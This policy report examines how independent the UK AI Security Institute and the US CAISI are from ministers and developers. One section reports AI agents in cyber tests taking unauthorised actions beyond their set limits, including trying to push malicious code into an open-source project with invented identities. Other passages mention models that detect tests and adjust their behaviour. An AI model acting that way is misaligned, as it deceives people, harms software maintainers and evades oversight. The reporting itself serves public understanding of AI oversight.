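# Where governments place the bodies that review frontier AI models, and how independent those bodies are

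## What independence means for a body that reviews AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and, once a developer connects them to other programs, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, and several governments now test them, often before the public can use them. Where a government places its testers affects who can change, delay or suppress their findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, the United States has turned to both its Commerce Department and an intelligence agency, and the European Union relies on an office of the European Commission.

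Before a model is released, testers mostly give it hard or forbidden tasks and record what it does. For example, they check whether it can break into a computer system or guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. They also attack its safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse such requests, to see how much effort it takes to get round them. These tests produce findings, which are conclusions about what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Deciding whether the company can release the model is a separate step, and a different body may be responsible for it.

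Misuse is the clearest reason for governments to take part in reviewing AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together the evidence on AI risks. Over 100 experts contributed to it, under a mandate from the countries that attended a summit at Bletchley in England. According to the release announcing the report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in a clean result, and it lacks much of what a state knows about weapons and attacks. A review body, meaning a public organisation that tests or assesses AI models and reports what it finds, can compensate for both the conflict of interest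 and the missing knowledge.

### Independence from whom

Suppose a country sets up a Model Testing Office inside its ministry of industry. Taxpayers fund it, its staff may not own shares in AI companies, and the law requires every developer to hand over a new model two months before release. In its first spring, the office finds that a model from the country's largest developer gives real help to a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The minister, who is about to open that developer's new data centre and can dismiss the office's director at will, asks the director to hold the report until July while someone rechecks the figures. The director agrees, and the developer releases the model in May. Nobody has altered the finding, and the company has put no pressure on anyone. The office is independent of the developer, but the minister has still been able to delay its report until after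 the release.

Moving the office out of the ministry and giving its director a seven-year term that no minister can cut short removes the minister's leverage. But if the office is funded by fees from developers who volunteer their models, a developer can put pressure on it just by hinting that the next model may go to a friendlier tester.

Political scientists who study regulators distinguish between independence from politicians and independence from the regulated firms. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, suggest that an agency closely controlled by politicians should be fairly free of the firms, because it "cannot be a servant of two masters". That may hold for a regulator with legal powers over an industry, but a small testing unit that a minister can close at any time, and that also needs the developers' goodwill, could easily lack independence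 from both.

### The forms a review body can take

The British Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, a guide for government departments, provides a usable list of the options. It sorts public bodies by how much freedom from ministers each needs to do its job.

| Form | Position in law | Who chooses the leadership | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or taskforce | Part of the department, usually without legislation | Minister or an official | Department's budget |
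| Executive agency | Part of the department, with separate management | Minister, through a civil service process | Department's budget |
| Non-departmental public body | Usually a legal person of its own | Ministers normally appoint the chair and non-executive members | Mostly a grant from the department, sometimes a levy |
| Non-ministerial department | A department with no minister of its own | Usually the sponsoring minister, often after scrutiny by Parliament | Usually its own vote of money from Parliament |
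| Parliamentary body | Outside the executive, usually under its own legislation | Usually Parliament | Usually its own vote of money from Parliament |

The big legal step, becoming a legal person, comes between the second row and the third. A legal person can sign contracts, hold data and go to court in its own name. An office or an executive agency cannot, so its parent department (the ministry that houses it and controls its staff, money or legal identity) signs any agreement with a developer and can change the unit's job without consulting anyone. An executive agency gains a chief executive, targets and accounts, which change its management more than its legal position. Even a non-departmental body works within a strategic framework that ministers set. The UK government's current guidance page, *Public bodies*, lists the Health and Safety Executive as a non-departmental body and the Food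 Standards Agency as a non-ministerial department.

Another aspect of independence is whether the body is statutory, meaning that it is established by an act of the legislature. The executive alone cannot abolish or redefine a statutory body. The act can also impose duties, such as a duty to publish, that no minister can waive.

The independent commission, a statutory body with several members that sits outside any department, takes this furthest. The United States has used this form since Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission nearly 140 years ago. Congressional Digest's *Presidential Firing Power* (2026) describes the usual design, in which members serve staggered terms, the two parties divide the seats, and the president can remove a member early only for causes listed in the statute. Terms generally last longer than a president's four years, and the Constitutional Accountability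 Center's *Rule of Law* argues that this prevents complete upheaval when an administration changes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counted 33 multi-member bodies in the US executive branch with at least one full-time, Senate-confirmed member, and found limits on removal in the statutes of only 16. How far such limits bind a president is a constitutional question.

### Six questions to put to any design

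A review body's legal form is a limited guide to its independence, since two executive agencies can differ a good deal in what they may publish or whom they may inspect. Six questions are more useful for identifying where a finding could be lost.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the head? Open dismissal is rare. A head who hopes for a second term can work out unprompted which findings would be unwelcome. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, describe how Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chair of its competition authority after rows with ministers over measures against former state utilities. Refusals to reappoint made up by far the largest group of political departures they came across.

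2. Who sets the budget? Testing takes costly computing time and people whom developers would gladly hire. A budget cut leaves no mark on any report; the body simply tests fewer models, or tests them less thoroughly. Fees from industry are an awkward remedy. Standard indices count them as a sign of independence from politicians, and the same fees make a review body more dependent on developers.

3. Who may give instructions? Political direction seldom has to touch a conclusion. An order to examine foreign models first, or to leave out a class of risk, limits what there is to find. A legal ban on instructions does not stop a minister from telephoning, though it makes the call riskier.

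4. Who decides on publication? Whoever controls this can suppress a finding without altering it. The report stays in a drawer, comes out after the model does, or shrinks to a summary that omits the one figure that mattered. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model helped with a virus would itself be a help. Much then depends on who judges what to hold back, and whether they face a deadline.

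5. What access does the body have by right? Under a voluntary access agreement a developer lets the reviewer in and may decline next time, so a reviewer who wants to see the next model has a reason to be gentle about this one. A compulsory information power, with a penalty for refusal, weakens that reason. Depth of access counts too. If a model can recognise a test, a reviewer who can only send it questions may end up measuring its good manners.

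6. What does an adverse finding trigger? If nothing follows, a developer can read the report and carry on. If release stops automatically, everyone with money or prestige in the launch has a motive to go to work on the finding itself. A body whose findings have heavy consequences therefore needs better protection on the other five points.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A body can lack independence in practice even if its statute answers all six questions well. Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a ban on instructions. Actual independence is how far a body decides for itself in practice. Researchers have measured both for European regulators of banking, telecoms, energy and other sectors, and found that formal independence is not a reliable guide to actual independence.

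The usual index of formal independence comes from Gilardi's *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), which compares regulators across 17 countries and 7 sectors. Among other things, it scores the length of the head's term, the rules on dismissal, the source of the budget, and whether anyone can overturn the agency's decisions. Utility regulators scored considerably higher than regulators of food safety, medicines and the environment. Gilardi explains this partly by arguing that governments limit their own control to reassure investors. A body that tests AI models for danger is closer to the food and medicines regulators, so its founders may feel less pressure to give up control.

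Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, measured actual independence using factors such as staff movement between the agency and politics or industry, the partisanship of appointments, and outsiders' influence on regulation. When Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal and actual independence for 16 regulators, formal independence from politicians explained about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence, and the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less so. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

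Hanretty and Koop had a bigger sample, 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, but a cruder measure. They traced the tenure of 321 chief executives and calculated how often they were replaced, and how often a new one arrived within six months of a change of government. They found that formal independence did have a modest effect. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical difference between regulators in the sample) added around 0.2 to the score for actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law, about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. The result for formal independence is somewhat fragile. Its raw correlation with actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after adjusting for other factors, and it is no longer statistically significant by the usual thresholds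 if the six-month window becomes nine or twelve. Still, as Hanretty and Koop observe, a legislature can change a statute far more easily than a country's attitude to law.

Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) surveyed 554 political appointees and 4,776 career executives in 2014 and 2020, and found that independent agencies were neither more expert than ordinary ones nor well insulated from presidents. A president can name the chair, appoint party loyalists, or leave seats empty until a commission lacks the quorum to act. Small agencies also suffer from neglect because nobody in the White House or Congress has time for them, and a new AI commission might well start out small.

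Independence does not guarantee good work. Gilardi and Maggetti note that Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, but failed to prevent the financial crisis. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports a study of European competition authorities that found no significant effect of their independence on inflation or foreign investment.

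These studies all concern regulators with established powers, mostly over ordinary markets. AI review bodies are new, face a few very large developers and often have no power to compel anyone. Hanretty and Koop also measured only independence from politicians. How often a body's head is replaced is a poor guide to whether its findings are published, because a head can serve a full term through two elections while reports sit unpublished.

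### Capture

Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees, through dependence, shared staff, lobbying or shared outlook. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for that industry's benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler gave the example of the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, which were looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where railways depended on the short hauls that trucks were taking from them. Above all, he expected industries to want control over the entry of rivals. On that view, large AI developers would welcome a compulsory test that smaller competitors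 could not afford.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think that scholars and commentators diagnose it far too readily. An often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer assured a railway president that the new railway commission would come round to the railways' point of view. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted this. Carpenter and Moss argue that a claim of capture needs three things: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. When capture is weak, regulation still does more good than having none.

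Two of the kinds of capture described in Carpenter and Moss's book fit AI review better than Stigler's entry barriers do. Corrosive capture makes rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. In cultural capture, officials come to see problems as the firms see them and may not notice. Testers who trained at AI companies, use the companies' tools and may go back to work there are plainly exposed to cultural capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, though, a shared background is only grounds for suspicion. A charge of capture would require evidence that a test or report became weaker, against the public interest, and that a developer worked to weaken it.

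### The democratic objection

Making a review body independent of ministers also makes it less accountable to the voters who put those ministers in office. According to Devins and Lewis, American Republicans defend presidential control of agencies as a way to make them answerable to the people. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Separation of Powers* adds that experts cannot take the politics out of policymaking, because even undisputed facts do not determine how a government should respond.

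The usual reply is that independent bodies answer to the public in other ways. They publish reports, courts can review their decisions, and legislators can question their leaders, change their statutes or cut their funding. The UK Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies* treats functional independence as compatible with financial oversight and accountability.

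The objection has more force against decisions than against findings. If facts do not dictate a response, that is a fair argument for letting elected politicians choose the response, but not for letting them edit the facts first. Findings still depend on choices that are partly value judgments, such as which dangers to test for and how much help to a would-be poisoner is too much, and a legislature could reasonably make those choices itself. Secrecy makes this reply to the objection harder to sustain. If a review body must withhold most of its reports on security grounds, courts and voters have very little to judge it by, and accountability rests mainly with whichever legislators have permission to read the reports.

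## The UK AI Security Institute inside a government department

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate, a unit of civil servants inside a ministry, and no act of Parliament establishes it. Since November 2023 it has had two names and two parent departments and has worked under three prime ministers.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. That year his government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In November, at the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute.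 The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a command paper. Ministers present command papers to Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on them and they do not bind later ministers.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT the same month. According to the UK government's 22 July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI moved there too.

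Official pages from that autumn list the institute under different departments. The AI Security Institute's own website still described it as part of DSIT, including under a post of 30 November, four months after the break-up. The government's central website lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which matches the July decision, so the DSIT label is out of date. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also appears on speeches and letters about AI, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds posts both there and in the Cabinet Office.

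In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. Reorganisations on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had only just recovered from its creation in 2023. Dunlop also points out that the AI minister, previously supported by one department, now has responsibilities split between two. The criticism concerns DSIT as a whole, but a testing unit with no legal identity of its own is subject to every reorganisation of its parent department.

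### What ministers can do without a statute

Because no law defines the institute, ministers can change its name, its job or its place in government by announcement, and they have changed all three. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which DSIT would handle elsewhere. Kyle had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from.

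Some of this is reasonable, since a small team cannot test for everything and an elected minister has a fair claim to decide which dangers come first. Kyle also left open the possibility that models themselves might cause harm, not only the people misusing them. But he dropped a class of risk from the programme without a vote, and Parliament got its formal statement only after the speech in Munich (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute is now unlikely to publish an unwelcome finding about bias, because studying bias is no longer its job.

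The government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to support economic growth. There is no sign that the agreement affected any test of Anthropic's models, but the same department was seeking an economic partnership with the company while testing its products.

Ministers continue to set the institute's tasks. In a speech in October 2026, Narayan announced that it would publish its first views on technical standards shortly after he finished speaking. In November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham has given the institute more to do and shows no wish to close it. But he could close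 it, and even DSIT, a department with a seat in cabinet, lasted little more than three years.

### Leadership, money and staff

The institute is led by two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. No statute sets their terms or limits the reasons for removing them. Ordinary civil service rules give officials some protection, since departments must recruit on merit and ministers do not dismiss individual civil servants. A department can still move an official to another post or abolish the post in a reorganisation.

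Jade Leung's career is the clearest example of overlap between the institute's leaders and the prime minister's staff. In August 2025 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), the adviser would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and help the country gain from AI and prepare for its effects. In September 2026 Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new roles, vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

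The AI Taskforce has a different purpose from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers gave it the job of carrying out the national AI strategy, boosting growth and spreading AI through public services. The AI Taskforce and the institute both sit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*.

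Leung's double role is useful because someone who knows the test results can speak up when the Taskforce decides where the state should use AI. But it also ties a senior figure at the institute to a body that succeeds when people adopt the products the institute tests. The combination is not new; in the September announcement, Narayan thanked Leung for both building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, the areas the government has picked for new data centres. Nobody has suggested that Leung softened a finding, but if the institute publishes a mild report on a model that the Taskforce wants to use, outsiders cannot rule out that the two are connected.

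The institute is funded through its parent department, so ministers can cut its budget without a parliamentary vote specifically on the institute. The Prime Minister's Office says that the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It does not say how much of this the institute will receive. For comparison, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was putting £1.6 billion into Britain's own AI capabilities, including £500 million directly into British AI firms.

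The institute has over 100 technical staff and advertises on its recruitment page that they include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hiring from developers is hard to avoid because few other places train people to work on frontier models. Those who join must follow the usual civil service rules, which require officials to declare relevant interests and some to get permission before taking an outside job when they leave. These rules were written for officials in general and do not settle, for instance, whether a tester should evaluate a model that former colleagues built, or how long someone who has seen one company's unreleased model should wait before joining a competitor.

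The best-known moves in the other direction involve politicians and their advisers. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research with public money. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), published by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what assessment it had made before agreeing. Parliament set up ARIA by statute in 2022 with considerable freedom from ministers, so giving the AI Security Institute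 the same legal standing would not, by itself, keep it independent of developers.

### What an adverse finding sets in motion

Developers choose whether to show the institute their models, and it has no legal power to compel them. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), an answer to Parliament, reported that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after. In June 2026 the government told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to receive two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

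When testers find a problem, they tell the developer and recommend fixes. Narayan told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that they also inform ministers and talk to regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees online safety. The institute cannot impose a fix or delay a release, and this is the weakest point of the British arrangement. In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if the institute judged that a model seriously risked helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Narayan (2026) answered for DSIT in *Artificial Intelligence*.

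The measures the government announced in October 2026 did not include such a power. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to extend two pilots that had used AI to find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. It would look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to emergencies caused by autonomous AI systems. Ministers also confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Narayan could only appeal to the companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

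In the speech that launched the package, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state had nobody who could enforce them. The institute has the opposite problem, because it has plenty of expertise but no right of entry. An act of Parliament let the 1833 inspectors enter a working mill whether or not its owner agreed.

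### What the institute publishes

No law requires the institute to publish its findings or prevents a minister from withholding them. It still publishes a good deal. Its Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of testing, though it was released with an approving comment from Narayan, as Computer Weekly reported. In April 2026 the institute found Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). More recently it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

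The institute has also published an account of an embarrassing incident in its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, during tests of cyber skills, some AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond the limits their testers had set. The institute identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the legal news service Out-Law reported, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to press for its approval. The institute knew of no real-world harm but called it a serious security incident. According to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, the institute said that active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner and that it would look to introduce this.

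The institute had made the incident public by early August. On 7 September the minister gave Parliament a written statement on recent advances and accidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026; HCWS314). He cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also named the institute, with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations whose AI agents had done things their operators never intended. Although both the institute and the minister disclosed the failure, the detailed public figures come from the institute's investigation of its own conduct.

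Parliament has had more trouble getting the institute's attention. On the day of Narayan's statement, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne said that the committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had heard nothing definite until that week, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. The slow reply may mean only that the staff were busy, as they were then dealing with the July incident. But civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of their minister, so MPs have no relationship with the institute separate from their relationship with the government.

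### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell sent the prime minister a four-page letter. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI on its current course could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and the directors saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

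The next day, Burnham read two passages from the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) aloud to the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. His office then put the letter on the government website, and the institute also posted it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Prime Minister's Office says Burnham asked the institute to publish it.

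Publication exposed an error in press coverage. In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, posted that evening, the prime minister reads the directors' cautious sentence about self-improving AI, then adds in his own words that the prospect has "come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the institute. By the end of the day, the prime minister's claim, which was stronger than the directors' sentence, had been reported around the world as the institute's judgement.

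The letter is good evidence that the directors will give a prime minister an alarming assessment plainly and include the doubts. It is less clear whether they would tell him something he did not want to hear. Burnham had said in September that AI would top the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and he told the committee that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. The directors' warning therefore supported an announcement that was already in preparation. A letter telling him that a model the Taskforce was about to install across the civil service was unsafe would be a harder test of their candour, and he would also decide whether to publish it.

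Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and one of the four principles he set out for it was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. On the same day, his office offered the companies the institute's help with "independent evaluation". The institute does not belong to any developer, but it is not independent of Burnham, whose central office houses both the institute and the Taskforce.

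### The promised statute

The government once intended to change this. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Parliament could enact either measure without the other.

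Neither has happened. Three months after making the promise, Kyle left the plan out of his letter on the institute's new name and remit. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the full range of interventions remained under consideration, and said in October that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". The measures the Prime Minister's Office listed on 30 November include a cyber security bill but nothing to change the institute's legal position.

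The July 2026 reorganisation moved the institute, which tests AI models for danger, into the prime minister's own department. By contrast, the government announced in the same set of changes that a new agency would run civil service pensions, recruitment and security vetting at arm's length.

### Staying inside or moving out

Speed is the best argument for leaving the institute where it is. The institute evaluated Mythos in April 2026, and by 15 April two ministers had warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to find security weaknesses that once took rare expertise to find. The directors' November letter reached Parliament a day after they sent it. A separate body could also write to ministers, but its staff would be less likely to be present when ministers decide what to do. Devins and Lewis found that small independent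 agencies in Washington suffer from neglect, and a separate institute could face the same problem.

Access to secrets is another advantage. Kyle's letter describes close work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is classified. A separate body could employ people with security clearance, but it would have to earn the trust that the institute already has.

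Pay is a weaker argument for moving the institute out of the department. The institute advertises a special structure within government that lets it work like a start-up, and it has recruited from leading developers. This freedom depends on exceptions that ministers and the Treasury grant and can withdraw, but moving out would not solve that problem, because Treasury controls on senior pay also cover most arm's-length bodies. Parliament could write the flexibility into law.

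The case for separating the institute from its department rests mostly on problems that have not yet occurred publicly. No one has shown that a minister changed or suppressed the institute's findings, and the institute has published alarming results about Anthropic's models and about its own tests. That record is encouraging but limited, because the published warnings have generally suited ministers who wanted to be seen taking AI risks seriously. A government whose growth plans depended on a particular developer would have different incentives, and it would inherit all the powers described here. If it delayed a report, the public would probably never know the report existed.

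The advantages of being inside a department come from direct communication and shared secrets. They do not depend on a minister's power to redefine the institute or decide when it publishes, so Parliament could remove those powers and leave the institute in the Cabinet Office. Britain has a similar arrangement for official statistics. Many government statisticians work inside ministries, but under a code of practice based on a 2007 act, the senior statistician rather than the minister decides what to release and when. A similar rule for the institute would also have to name someone outside the department to decide which test details must stay secret.

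## The US testing centre inside the Commerce Department

Like its British counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no statute of its own, but it sits one layer deeper in the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards within the Department of Commerce, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. On paper, CAISI's director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In 2026, according to press reports based on unnamed officials, people in the White House bypassed that chain of command, first to stop CAISI publishing its assessments and later to bring its senior staff under their own direction.

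### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the direction of President Joe Biden. Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, saying that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In autumn 2026, after President Donald Trump's administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, the centre's official name became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST had retitled its general web page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September 2026. The centre used the name CAISI for most of that year.

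The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It is to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also to assess foreign models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The same small staff therefore tests American models for danger and helps defend their developers against foreign regulation. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because it exists mainly to promote economic growth. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the energy, war or state department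 for this reason.

### Law, money and access

No law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department announces who will lead CAISI, and no statute gives that person a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal. The Senate must approve NIST's director, but that gives no security to CAISI, which is a unit inside NIST.

Congress gives the centre little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the figure at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. By Transformer's count, the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both budget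 comparisons imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million.

The centre has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But its small budget may already be affecting results. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The companies wrote those documents and chose whom to credit, so the credits are only rough evidence of what each tester found.

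CAISI's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Neither the companies nor other parts of the government have to act on an adverse finding. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision.

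### Three heads between April and July

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. It replaced him almost immediately with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A department spokesman confirmed to Mitchell that the department had selected Fall.

Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, while Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. The reason for his removal is less certain. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A Commerce official told Mitchell only that the department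 had decided to move in a different direction.

It is reasonable to object to putting a developer's recent employee in charge of testing that developer's models. A government worried about this conflict of interest could have excluded Burns at the start, or kept him away from decisions about Anthropic. If the Post's account is right, removing him within days looks more like a reaction to a quarrel with one company. Later appointees will know that the White House may object to a past employer.

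Fall resigned after about three months. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesperson, confirmed the resignation to Axios on 20 July (*Scoop*, 2026). The department also said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head, Mitchell reported the same day in *SCOOP* (2026). Some later accounts suggest that the White House forced Fall out as well, but the department's statement and Mitchell's two sources describe a resignation, and no official has publicly given a reason for it.

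Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had won confirmation as NIST's director only that month, according to NIST (2026). In November he was still leading both NIST and CAISI. A Senate-confirmed official may have more influence in Washington than a CAISI director would. But Raman also has a national laboratory to run and protect, and CAISI has had no full-time head to defend its findings since July.

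### The reported order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources, who identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government.

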